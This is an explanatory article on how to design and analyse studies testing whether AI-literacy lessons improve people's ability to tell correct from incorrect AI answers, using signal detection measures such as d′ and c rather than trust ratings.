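# How to test whether AI education improves reliance on AI or only changes how much people trust it

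## Why a change in trust does not show better reliance

AI education is any lesson, text, tutorial, practice session or warning meant to help people use AI output well. It ranges from a school unit on how a classifier learns to a one-line notice under a chatbot's text box that its answers may contain mistakes. The European Union's AI Act writes this aim into law by defining AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI systems in an informed way and recognise the harm such systems can do.

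People usually hope that AI education will help learners use AI output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers often test this by measuring whether learners' trust in AI, or how often they follow it, has changed. Either can change without learners getting better at noticing which answers are wrong.

### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is an attitude toward an AI system. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires that ask people how far they agree with statements about how dependable the system is. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or following the system's output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress this difference in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. In their example, a programmer relies too much on AI by accepting generated code with a security hole in it, perhaps while knowing enough to have done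 otherwise. This counts as overreliance regardless of how the programmer felt about the system.

Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time, lighten their workload or find out what it can do. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers that measured how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add that people may have to rely on a system they distrust. Someone may also trust a system highly because its answers happen to agree with their own, without having assessed those answers.

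When a person decides whether to accept an AI output, and the output is either correct or incorrect, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The output is correct | The output is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance, then, means accepting incorrect output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Usage varies, and Ibrahim and colleagues also count it as over-reliance when someone hands the system a decision they should not have delegated. The table applies only when someone knows the right answer, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that the output of large language models can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Studies of reliance mostly avoid this problem by using questions with known answers.

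### Telling outputs apart and accepting fewer of them

Correct AI outputs tend to look more believable to a reader than incorrect ones, but the two overlap, since some errors are fluent and some truths look odd. Suppose a person accepts any output that looks believable enough to pass a certain threshold. What they accept then depends on two separate things, their discrimination and their response bias. Discrimination, which psychologists also call sensitivity, is how different correct and incorrect outputs look to them. Response bias, or criterion, is where their threshold sits, which reflects their general readiness to accept AI output, whether or not it is correct. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing judgments made under uncertainty, measures discrimination as d′ and response bias as c.

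AI education can improve discrimination, which is the ability to tell correct AI answers from wrong ones, or it can change how willing people are to accept any answer. A tutorial that teaches students to look up references may improve discrimination by helping them spot fabricated references they would previously have accepted. A warning that chatbots make mistakes gives no information about which answers are wrong. People who heed it become more reluctant to accept any answer, so they reject more correct answers as well as more errors. The increase in rejected errors is easy to mistake for learning.

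In an invented example, a class works through a set of questions with an AI assistant that answers half of them correctly. Before a training session, the students accept 69% of the correct answers and 50% of the incorrect ones. Afterward, they accept 50% of the correct answers and 31% of the incorrect ones.

After the training, over-reliance has fallen from 50% to 31%, but the share of correct answers that students reject has risen from 31% to 50%. The students are more reluctant to accept any answer and no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, since d′ is about 0.5 both before and after. A report that gave only the fall in over-reliance would make the training look like a success.

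### What the usual evidence leaves out

A trust questionnaire would probably show lower trust in this class after the session. It might show the same drop in a class that had learned to recognise errors and was surprised by how many it found. The questionnaire measures trust in the system as a whole, whereas discrimination is the difference between how people treat correct output and how they treat incorrect output. Even a carefully validated rating of the whole system can't measure that difference.

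Trust ratings remain in use partly because many people who study AI in practice want to know whether anyone will use it. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, found 20 articles that discussed the need for enough trust to bring about adoption. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, a scoping review of public perceptions, recommends promoting AI literacy as a way for health care providers to gain public trust. The level of trust is a sensible measure for studying adoption, but it isn't evidence about whether people use the system well once they have it.

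Overall acceptance rates do record behaviour, but they don't show whether students accept the right answers. In the invented class, the rate falls from 59.5% of all answers to 40.5%. A different class could finish its training accepting 60% of the correct answers and 21% of the incorrect ones. Its overall rate would also be 40.5%, but its students would be far better than the first class at separating good answers from bad. Raees and Papangelis found two measures in wide use that also don't account for whether the AI was right. Eight of their 22 papers measured how often people agree with the AI, and eight measured how often people switch to its answer after seeing it.

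Another weakness of agreement as a measure is that a student who already had the same answer in mind will agree with the assistant without having relied on it. For that reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. The measures relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) depend on that first answer.

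Over-reliance is a better measure than either because it takes correctness into account, but it covers only one column of the table. A class that cut its acceptance of incorrect answers from 50% to 31% while still accepting 69% of the correct ones would have learned a good deal, yet it would have the same over-reliance figure as the class that learned nothing. A student who rejects every answer the assistant gives has no over-reliance. In the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance, so at least five reported over-reliance without under-reliance (some of these may have captured the rejection of correct advice with another measure). Reporting only under-reliance causes the same problem when a lesson aims to reduce excessive suspicion of AI. If the only reported result is that people reject less correct output, they may merely have started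 to accept more of everything.

Accuracy looks like the way out, because it counts both kinds of error. Take it as the share of answers that the students handle rightly, accepting the correct and rejecting the incorrect. Keep the acceptance rates of the invented class as they are, and change only how often the assistant is right:

| Share of the assistant's answers that are correct | Handled rightly before training | Handled rightly after training |
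|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.8% | 65.2% |
| 50% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 80% | 65.2% | 53.8% |

The same change in the students raises accuracy by more than 11 points, leaves it unchanged, or lowers it by more than 11 points, depending on the mix of questions the researchers chose. Accuracy correctly reflects discrimination only in the middle row, where the two kinds of error happen to cancel. Studies also usually score the final answer, and a student who rightly rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one, so the score partly reflects how good the student is at the subject. Accuracy was nonetheless the most common measure in the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, appearing in 16 of them. They observe that people who always follow a highly accurate system will score well.

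### Calibration is a different goal

In much of the literature on trust in AI, the stated aim is calibration. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, take the term from Lee and See's 2004 work on trust in automation. On this view, trust is calibrated when a user's confidence in a system matches what the system can and cannot do. Too much confidence is overtrust, and too little is undertrust.

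In its simplest measurable form, calibration is a match between average trust and average reliability. Someone who expects a system to be right 70% of the time is well calibrated in this sense if it is right 70% of the time. Suppose this person acts on that belief by accepting 70 of every 100 outputs at random. On average, they will accept 49 of the 70 correct outputs and 21 of the 30 incorrect ones, which is 70% of each. Their reliance matches the system's reliability, but they don't discriminate between correct and incorrect outputs at all. They also make the right decision in only 58 of 100 cases, by accepting 49 correct outputs and rejecting 9 incorrect ones, compared with 70 if they had accepted everything.

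A person can also rely on the system much less than its record warrants and still distinguish its correct outputs from its incorrect ones fairly well. An example is someone who accepts 35 of the 70 correct outputs and 3 of the 30 incorrect ones.

The distinction matters for teaching because calibration in this sense can be easy to achieve. If a teacher tells a class that the assistant is right seven times in ten, the students' average expectation may immediately become correct, but they still won't know which answers to doubt.

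### A claim that AI literacy recalibrates trust

Haritz and colleagues run the two goals together in a September 2026 paper that proposes a framework for teaching machine learning in schools and reviews earlier research in support of it. They argue that AI literacy recalibrates trust rather than simply raising it. They later say that education should bring people into a "calibrated middle range" of familiarity with AI, where they can distinguish the contexts in which a system is likely to succeed from those in which it is likely to fail. That ability is discrimination, at least between kinds of situation, and a well-matched average level of trust would not provide it.

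Part of the evidence Haritz and colleagues cite is a 2025 study of medical AI by Yao, Zhou and colleagues in *BMC Medical Ethics*. By Haritz and colleagues' account, the study found that digital literacy raised trust while AI literacy lowered it. Yao, Zhou and colleagues attributed the drop to "informed skepticism", because people who knew more about AI were more aware of its risks. The study's title describes a cross-sectional framework, which means comparing people at one point in time. Such a study can find that people who know more about AI trust it less, but it doesn't teach anyone and then look for a change. The cited result also concerns the level of trust. People who know more about AI and trust it less might reject more wrong diagnoses, reject more right ones, or do as their doctor says regardless.

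A drop in trust alone does not justify the word "recalibrates". The drop moved the sceptics closer to calibration if people had trusted medical AI more than its record deserved, but further away if people had trusted it too little. To tell which happened, we need to know how often the AI is right.

Surveys disagree on whether people who know more about AI are more sceptical of it. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey with more than 13,000 respondents, 77.3% of self-described AI experts had much or very much confidence that AI can improve health care, against 48.5% of patients overall. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* reports an online survey of 475 people in the United Kingdom, most of them current or former cancer patients, in which trust rose steeply with how well people thought they understood AI in cancer care. Catherine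 Chen and Zhihan Cui surveyed 1,762 people in the United States and found both patterns, according to HealthExec's *Why do AI-savvy consumers harbor skepticism toward medical AI?* Frequent users of AI readily trusted AI-assisted diagnoses, while those who ranked themselves among the best informed tended to mistrust them. In all three surveys, people judged their own knowledge or reported their own habits, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even if the surveys had agreed, they would not have shown whether knowledgeable people are better at catching a wrong diagnosis.

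Haritz and colleagues do cite a more useful study, an experiment by Chiang and Yin on how lessons in machine learning affect laypeople's reliance on it. According to their description, people who had the lessons relied on models that performed well and held back when the output was uncertain or flawed. That would show better discrimination if the acceptance rates match the description. Haritz and colleagues also acknowledge that their own framework's link to calibrated trust is theoretical so far, and they call for classroom studies of students' reliance behaviour as well as their trust.

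*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* partly describes the measurement missing for medical AI. It proposes judging literacy by demonstrated proficiency in decisions that involve AI and by evidence of calibrated trust, instead of by course completion. To make the full measurement, researchers would have to teach some people and not others, show both groups a system's diagnoses, some right and some wrong, and record which ones each person accepts. If the lesson lowers acceptance of wrong and right diagnoses alike, as in the invented class, it may have taught only scepticism. If people accept fewer of the wrong diagnoses and as many of the right ones as before, they have learned to tell them apart. To make a claim about calibration, researchers would also have to compare how accurate people believe the system to be with its actual accuracy on those cases.

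## Designing a study that can detect better discrimination

Whether a study can show that a lesson improves discrimination depends on choices that the researchers make before anyone takes part.

### Correct and incorrect answers to the same questions

A test needs correct AI answers as well as errors, even though including them leaves room for fewer of the errors the lesson is about. People who have become suspicious of everything will do well on a test of errors alone. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a study of training in telling real images from AI-generated ones, reports that earlier training of this kind often made people more sceptical of real images too, which a test without real images would have missed.

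*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on ways of presenting AI advice, shows what a general shift in reliance looks like when a test includes both correct and incorrect advice. Participants in one condition followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice. In another condition, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. People in the second condition therefore followed more advice of both kinds, by 9.6 percentage points when it was correct and 8.4 when it was incorrect. A test with only one kind of advice would have made this shift look like a difference in discernment, favoring the first condition if all the advice was incorrect and the second if it was all correct.

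The correct and incorrect answers also have to be otherwise alike. If the incorrect ones are longer or deal with more obscure subjects, people can score well by noticing length or by knowing the subject. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using the same questions for both. Three language models produced a correct answer, a slightly wrong answer and a seriously wrong answer to each of 54 general questions, and each participant saw only one version of a question. The models contributed equally to each kind of answer, so a model's writing style couldn't reveal which answers were wrong. The researchers checked the facts by hand, then used two language models to confirm that the wrong answers were inconsistent with the correct one.

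Matching the correct and incorrect answers matters most for the feature the lesson teaches. If students learn to look up references, the correct answers in the test need references too, and those references must be real. Otherwise a student could get a perfect score by rejecting every answer that cites anything.

The errors should also vary in how hard they are to detect. Participants without search results rated the correct answers 3.98 out of 5 for accuracy on average, the slightly wrong ones 3.66 and the seriously wrong ones 3.01. A lesson may add little for obvious errors, because people catch them anyway, and a short lesson may not be enough to teach people to catch very subtle ones.

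### The share of errors

If a chatbot is wrong one time in ten, a realistic 20-item test would contain two errors, so each person's acceptance rate for incorrect answers could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers measures acceptance rates for both about equally well, but it makes the chatbot look less accurate than it is, so people may be more cautious than in daily life.

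In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 adults in the United States an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 among those who had seen one failure, $0.24 among those who had seen three and $0.21 among those who had seen five.

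The share of errors must therefore be the same for every group and on every occasion. Otherwise, the effect of a test with more errors could be mistaken for an effect of the lesson. Withholding feedback during the test also helps. Anthis and colleagues showed participants their own results only at the end, to stop them from learning along the way.

Raw counts can mislead even when the share of incorrect advice is constant. The AI in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice on 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. But participants did discriminate a little, because they overrode about 39% of the incorrect advice and 28% of the correct advice. If half the advice had been wrong and they had behaved the same way, most of their overrides would have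 fixed errors. The share of errors also affects how much caution is useful, but that is a separate question from how well people discriminate.

### The pattern of errors

Two tests with the same share of errors can affect people very differently if the errors follow different patterns. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) showed this in an experiment on class imbalance, where some categories are much rarer than others in an AI system's training data. They also studied base-rate neglect, people's tendency to give too little weight to how common something is.

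The 46 participants, all living in the United Kingdom, diagnosed fictitious patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue from a list of ten symptoms. After each diagnosis they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They had read in the instructions that colds are the most common human disease and that dengue is very rare in Europe. Each person diagnosed 60 cases with each of two models, in random order. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other on cases that were about 90% dengue. The models were right about 82% and 73% of the time on new cases, but the researchers picked 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each, so participants saw both models get half their cases right.

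With the balanced model, people who had been wrong switched to the AI's correct diagnosis 55% of the time (average RAIR 0.55), and people who had been right kept their answer against incorrect advice 58% of the time (average RSR 0.58). With the imbalanced model, RAIR fell to 0.12 and RSR rose to 0.75, and both differences were statistically significant. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the systematic errors and stopped relying on the AI altogether, even when it was right.

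The averages suggest that people's discrimination got worse, although the rise in RSR alone would look like better judgment. With the balanced model, people gave up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one 55% of the time and gave up a correct answer after wrong advice 42% of the time. With the imbalanced model, these figures were 12% and 25%, so people switched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. However, the two figures for each model come from different cases, and some cases may be harder than others.

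Participants also neglected base rates, though not for every disease. Before seeing advice, they chose dengue less often than a cold, as they should have, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold. The imbalanced model's advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced model's advice. As the trials went on, participants using the imbalanced model became more likely to choose dengue even in their first answers, before seeing its advice on the case. Those using the balanced model diagnosed dengue and influenza less often over time.

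The participants were lay people judging synthetic patients, so the size of the effects may not carry over to other settings. But if the AI's errors in a study of AI education are scattered in the test before the lesson and clustered in one topic in the test afterward, reliance may change a great deal even if the lesson did nothing.

### Asking for an answer before showing the AI's

RAIR and RSR require a first answer because they count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right. A first answer also shows whether someone who ended up wrong was misled. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutors and lay people judging tutoring decisions, counted a person as over-relying whenever both the person and the AI's suggestion were wrong. By that definition, even the control group, which saw no suggestions, had some over-reliance, although significantly less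 than the groups that saw them. Researchers who don't want to ask for a first answer can use a group without AI to estimate how often people would have been wrong anyway.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had participants answer each question before seeing advice, partly to engage people who were paid to take part online. They argue that showing advice immediately can produce artificially high over-reliance in people with no stake in the task. But many chatbot users never answer first, and the paper concedes that doing so is itself a kind of cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people think before they accept advice.

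If a lesson works by getting students to think before they read the chatbot's answer, a test that makes everyone do so gives the untrained group the same benefit, and the lesson will seem to have no effect. Showing the AI's answer at once avoids this problem and is closer to ordinary use, but few of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. A study can also include items that ask students for their own answer first, provided these come last, so that the habit doesn't carry over to the other items.

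Asking for a first answer also limits how many items count toward each measure. If someone is right 60% of the time on their own, the AI is right half the time, and the two make their mistakes independently, only about 5 of 24 items will count toward RAIR and about 7 toward RSR. Paying for only one of the two answers, chosen at random, would remove the incentive to hedge by giving a different answer each time. Bo and colleagues paid a bonus for a correct answer at either stage, and they note that participants may have hedged this way.

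### How many items, and how varied

Chance strongly affects a person's score when a test has few items. Someone who accepts half of all incorrect answers in the long run will typically score about 29 percentage points away from 50% on a test with 3 incorrect answers, 14 points with 12, and 9 points with 30. Longer tests reduce this error but can tire participants. Von Felten and colleagues needed 120 cases per person because so many couldn't be used to calculate RAIR and RSR, and they acknowledge the burden. Tired participants may stop checking and accept or reject answers out of habit. If that happens, their acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers will move closer together toward the end of the test.

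Adding participants makes up for short tests when comparing groups, but not for a narrow set of questions. Bo and colleagues had 400 participants each answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Results differed between the tasks, and the researchers warn that findings from one task may not hold for another. With only two questions per task, an effect within a task might also come from just one of them.

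As a practical compromise, Nahar and colleagues had each of their 560 participants rate only nine answers, but gave different participants different sets so that the study covered all 54 questions. They also rotated the correct and incorrect answers to each question across participants, so an unusually easy question affects ratings of both alike.

### Comparison groups

A group with no training shows how the test itself affects people, who may become warier as they come across obvious errors. This group is easy to run, but people in the trained group have also just spent half an hour learning about chatbots, so they may be tired or may have guessed what the researchers hope to find. A group that spends the same time on a neutral lesson, such as the history of chatbots, controls for these differences, as long as the lesson doesn't mention errors.

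Even then, it remains unclear which part of the lesson made the difference. Any lesson about chatbot errors tells people that chatbots make errors, and knowing this may be enough to make them accept fewer answers. To measure the effect of general caution alone, another comparison group should get only a one-sentence warning that answers may be wrong and that people should be careful. If trained people discriminate no better than this group, the study has no evidence that the rest of the lesson helped.

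Some experiments have already included such a group. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, one group saw the same advice as the control group, plus a fixed reminder to verify it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in total. One compared a general warning and a specific warning with a control group. It measured how far AI changed people's attitudes, so it doesn't show whether warnings help people spot errors. But the two warnings had effects of similar size, and without the general warning, readers might have credited the specific warning's effect to its specific content.

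A warning may also make people read more carefully, which could improve their discrimination, so researchers shouldn't assume that it changes only response bias. A warning and a lesson may produce different amounts of caution, so comparing them also requires acceptance rates for both correct and incorrect answers.

### Untaught errors and a later test

A lesson on fabricated references may help people catch fabricated references without improving their general ability to judge chatbot output. The narrower skill is still useful, but to find out whether people have gained the general one, the test should include kinds of error that the lesson didn't cover, such as outdated facts or faulty reasoning.

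If trained people reject more of the taught errors but treat other answers as before, they have learned to recognize those specific errors. If they also reject more untaught errors and still accept as many correct answers as before, the skill has carried over to new cases.

A test straight after the lesson can't show whether the effect lasts. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* cites an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, which improved discernment by 26.5% in the United States, but the improvement didn't last. The effect of warnings may fade too, since people learn to ignore a message they see all the time, as Bo and colleagues point out. Raees and Papangelis criticise the field for relying on one-off interactions. A second test some weeks later needs new questions, because people may remember the old ones, and it should include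 both the trained group and the warning group.

### Whether people could have spotted the errors

No lesson can improve discrimination if participants have no way of telling which answers are wrong. Students who have learned to look up references need the means and time to do so. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, some participants searched the web themselves before rating each answer. Compared with people who had no search results, they gave higher ratings to correct answers (4.16 against 3.98) and lower ratings to slightly wrong answers (3.42 against 3.66) and seriously wrong ones (2.63 against 3.01). This is the pattern expected when discrimination improves. When the researchers supplied the search results instead, ratings of wrong answers fell by similar amounts, but ratings of correct answers hardly changed.

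People who searched for themselves also rated the language model lower overall (3.33 versus 3.55), even though they were better at judging its answers.

Subject knowledge can matter as much as tools. When participants in *AI Knows Best?* saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, tutors over-relied on 66% of the questions it got wrong and lay participants on 75.5%. Bo and colleagues chose questions that anyone could reason about, rather than ones that people either know or don't. They also asked participants not to consult outside sources. That limits the effect of outside information on the measurements, but a study with the same rule couldn't test lessons about checking sources.

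Before the main study, researchers can give the test to a few people who know the subject, with unlimited time and full access to the web. If even they accept correct and incorrect answers at nearly the same rate, the errors are too hard to spot, and failing to find an effect would not be evidence about whether the lesson works.

### A specimen design

Suppose a university wants to test a 30-minute lesson on chatbot errors. The lesson teaches students to spot fabricated references and figures that don't add up, using both correct and incorrect answers as examples. The researchers assign 800 students at random to four groups of 200:

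- The no-training group takes the test straight away.
- The neutral group has a 30-minute lesson on the history of chatbots.
- The warning group has the same neutral lesson, followed by one sentence saying that chatbot answers may be wrong and asking students to check them carefully.
- The error-lesson group has the lesson under test, followed by the same sentence.

The researchers prepare 120 multiple-choice questions, each with a correct and an incorrect chatbot answer of similar length, tone and use of references. Half of the incorrect answers contain errors covered in the AI education, and the other half contain outdated facts or faulty reasoning. Each student sees 60 of the questions, and the researchers rotate the correct and incorrect versions across students. They also run a small pilot to confirm that well-informed people with web access can catch the errors.

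In the main test, students accept or reject 24 answers, 12 correct and 12 incorrect. Six of the incorrect answers contain kinds of error taught in the lesson. Students have web access, up to 90 seconds per answer and no feedback. They then answer 12 more questions themselves. After answering each one, they see the chatbot's answer, which is correct for half the questions, and may revise their own. Four weeks later, they accept or reject 24 new answers. Students take no test before the lesson, because random assignment makes the groups comparable and an earlier test would give everyone practice at finding errors.

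If students' d′ scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7, groups of 200 give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in d′. That is the difference between accepting 50% and 42% of incorrect answers while accepting 69% of correct ones. The researchers pre-register their predictions, which means that they record them publicly before collecting any data:

| Measure | Warning group compared with neutral group | Error-lesson group compared with warning group |
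|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct answers | Lower | Not lower |
| Acceptance of taught errors | Lower | Lower still |
| Acceptance of untaught errors | Lower | About the same |
| d′, all answers | About the same | Higher |
| c (higher means more reluctant to accept) | Higher | Slightly higher, as students accept fewer errors |
| RAIR | Lower | Not lower |
| RSR | Higher | Higher still |
| Trust questionnaire | Lower | No prediction |
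| d′ after four weeks | About the same | Higher, by a smaller amount |

The researchers also have to define "not lower" and "about the same" in advance. For acceptance of correct answers, "not lower" could mean no more than five percentage points below the warning group. The main test is whether d′ is higher in the error-lesson group than in the warning group. If it is higher but students also accept fewer correct answers, the lesson has both improved discrimination and increased caution. If the error-lesson group differs from the neutral group but not from the warning group, adding a one-sentence warning to a lecture on the history of chatbots would probably have had the same effect as the lesson.

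## Measuring discrimination and bias from accept and reject decisions

In the specimen design, the main result is a difference in d′ between two groups of students. Researchers can calculate a student's d′ from only the share of correct answers the student accepted and the share of incorrect answers the student accepted. Getting a measure of discrimination from these two shares requires a model of how people decide, and d′ can mislead when that model is wrong.

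### Impressions and a threshold

Psychologists adopted signal detection theory in the 1950s to study how people detect faint lights and tones. The same model can describe a student deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer.

The model formalizes the earlier description of a student who accepts any answer that looks believable enough to pass a threshold. It treats how correct an answer seems to the student as a single quantity, although that impression may depend on fluent wording, prior knowledge and whether the references exist. On a graph of how often each strength of impression occurs, correct and incorrect answers form two overlapping bell curves, with a higher average for correct answers.

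In this model, a student who accepts a wrong answer isn't necessarily guessing, because the answer may have looked right. As long as the curves overlap, no threshold can prevent all mistakes.

The signal is what people are trying to detect, which here is a correct AI answer. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct answers that the student accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of incorrect answers that the student accepts.

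### The formulas for d′ and c

Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the student accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. Response bias, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two averages. A c of 0 means the student has no bias toward accepting or rejecting, and a positive c means the student is reluctant to accept.

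We can't observe the impressions, but we can use the function z to calculate from the acceptance rates where the threshold lies on each curve. For any share p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the average. Half the area lies to the left of the average, so z(50%) is 0, while z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(93%) is about 1.5. Shares below one half give negative values, so z(31%) is about −0.5 and z(7%) is about −1.5. Spreadsheets provide this function under names such as NORM.S.INV.

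The two formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The formulas for d′ and c follow from setting the zero of the impression scale at the average incorrect answer, which puts the average correct answer at d′. If k is the threshold, a share F of the incorrect answers lies above k, so k = −z(F). A share H of the correct answers also lies above k, so their average is z(H) higher than k. The average correct answer is therefore at k + z(H), which gives d′ = z(H) − z(F). Subtracting the midpoint between the two averages, d′/2, from k gives the formula for c.

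Some older papers print the formula for d′ with its terms reversed. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, explains that psychologists have used two conventions for z with opposite signs. Both give the same results as long as the formula and z follow the same convention.

### A warning that moves only the threshold

Suppose the students in a class accept 69% of correct answers and 31% of incorrect ones. Their d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and their c is 0. They then read a warning that chatbots make mistakes, and each raises their threshold by one standard deviation. They now accept 31% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones. Their d′ is −0.5 − (−1.5), which is still 1, but their c has risen to 1.

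The table adds a third case, in which the same students become more lenient instead. In the last two columns, half of the chatbot's answers are correct.

| | c | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Difference | Answers handled rightly | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | −1 | 93% | 69% | 24 points | 62% | 57% |
| Before the warning | 0 | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 69% | 69% |
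| After the warning | 1 | 31% | 7% | 24 points | 62% | 82% |

Discrimination is the same in every row, but the other measures change. After the warning, the simple difference in acceptance falls from 38 to 24 points, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the warning had made students worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Another researcher who looked only at accepted answers would see the percentage correct rise from 69% to 82%, and might call the warning a success.

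The simple difference can also miss a real improvement. If a lesson changed the class's rates from 69% and 31% to 45% and 7%, the difference would still be 38 points, but d′ would rise from 1 to about 1.35.

The difference between the two acceptance rates is reliable when the threshold moves to the same distance on the other side of the midpoint. In the invented class described earlier, c went from −0.25 to 0.25 and the rates fell from 69% and 50% to 50% and 31%, so the difference was 19 points both times. Researchers can't count on a lesson to produce such a symmetrical shift.

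When d′ changes, c can change even if the threshold stays where it was. Suppose a lesson makes incorrect answers look half a standard deviation worse, while correct answers look the same as before and the threshold doesn't move. A class that had accepted 69% of correct answers and 31% of incorrect ones would then accept 69% and 16%. Its d′ would rise from 1 to 1.5, and its c would rise from 0 to 0.25 because the midpoint between the two distributions had moved, although the students were no warier of correct answers. A student who demands more from every answer would also have the same c as one to whom every answer looks slightly worse, since both reject the same answers.

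### Why not use the simple difference?

The simple difference is easier to explain than d′, but *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (Swets, 1986) argues that every measure of discrimination implies a model of how people decide. The simple difference is the right measure if people know for certain whether some answers are correct and guess about the rest.

A class that knows the truth about 38% of answers and accepts half of the others will accept 69% of correct answers and 31% of incorrect ones. If a warning makes these students accept only one in nine of the answers they are unsure about, they will accept 45% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones. The difference between the two rates is still 38 points because the students know as much as before. But if the signal detection model is right, students who lower their acceptance of incorrect answers from 31% to 7% will accept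 only 31% of correct ones.

Researchers can check which model fits by plotting an ROC curve, a graph of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The three rows of the table above are points on one ROC curve. The know-or-guess model predicts a straight line, and the signal detection model predicts a bowed curve. Swets reviewed data from several areas of psychology and other fields, and concluded that the data clearly contradicted know-or-guess models. He gave a near-failing grade of D to measures that depend on those models, including the simple difference and percentage correct. He gave d′ a C because it assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, and gave a B only to measures that let the widths differ.

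Some errors in chatbot answers may still fit the know-or-guess model better than the tasks Swets had in mind. A student who looks up a fabricated reference may find that it doesn't exist and be certain that something is wrong. If a lesson mainly teaches this kind of check, it makes sense to report the simple difference alongside d′ and see whether they agree.

The choice of measure matters less when groups differ greatly in skill. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) asked 44 fingerprint experts and 44 novices to judge 24 difficult pairs of prints each. The experts said "same" for 77% of matching pairs and 12% of non-matching pairs, while the novices said it for 70% and 52%. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.9 for the experts and 0.5 for the novices. When the researchers simulated more cautious or more lenient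 experts, the experts still scored higher than the novices on every measure. A half-hour lesson is unlikely to produce such a large gap, so a shift in bias could easily hide the lesson's effect or be mistaken for one.

### When someone accepts all or none

A student who rejects all 12 incorrect answers in a test has a false-alarm rate of 0. Since z(0) is minus infinity, d′ is infinite. Accepting every correct answer causes the same problem. Leaving these students out may remove the most discerning students in the class, or the most cautious.

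Such scores are common on short tests. If every student accepts 7% of incorrect answers in the long run, about 4 in 10 students will accept none on a test with 12 incorrect answers. If they accept 31%, only about 1 in 100 will. A warning that changes only response bias can therefore greatly increase the number of students whose scores need correcting.

Hautus simulated experiments to compare two common corrections for hit and false-alarm rates of 0 or 1. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to the number of answers accepted and 1 to the number shown, separately for correct and incorrect answers. Researchers apply it to everyone, even people without extreme rates. A student who accepted 9 of 12 correct answers and none of the 12 incorrect ones gets a hit rate of 9.5/13, or 73%, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/13, or 4%. This gives a d′ of about 2.4 and a c of about 0.6. The 1/(2N) rule changes only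 the extreme rates, where N is the number of correct or incorrect answers shown. When N is 12, it replaces a rate of 0 with 1/24 and a rate of 1 with 23/24.

In the simulations, the log-linear rule usually came closer to the true d′ and consistently underestimated it, while the 1/(2N) rule erred in either direction. Both were inaccurate when people accepted nearly everything. For example, with a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56.

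These distortions matter here because they depend on response bias. For example, the warning lowers acceptance of correct answers from 69% to 31% and of incorrect answers from 31% to 7%, which leaves the true d′ at 1. If each student judges 12 correct and 12 incorrect answers, the average estimate of d′ still falls, from about 0.98 to 0.88 with the log-linear rule and from about 1.08 to 0.90 with the 1/(2N) rule. The specimen design is meant to detect a difference of 0.2, so the correction alone could produce half to nearly all of that difference.

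Calculating one d′ from the whole group's acceptance rates avoids most extreme values, as Robson and colleagues point out, but it can underestimate discrimination if students have different thresholds. Suppose half of a class heeds the warning and the other half ignores it. Together they accept 50% of correct answers and 19% of incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of 0.89, although every student still has a d′ of 1.

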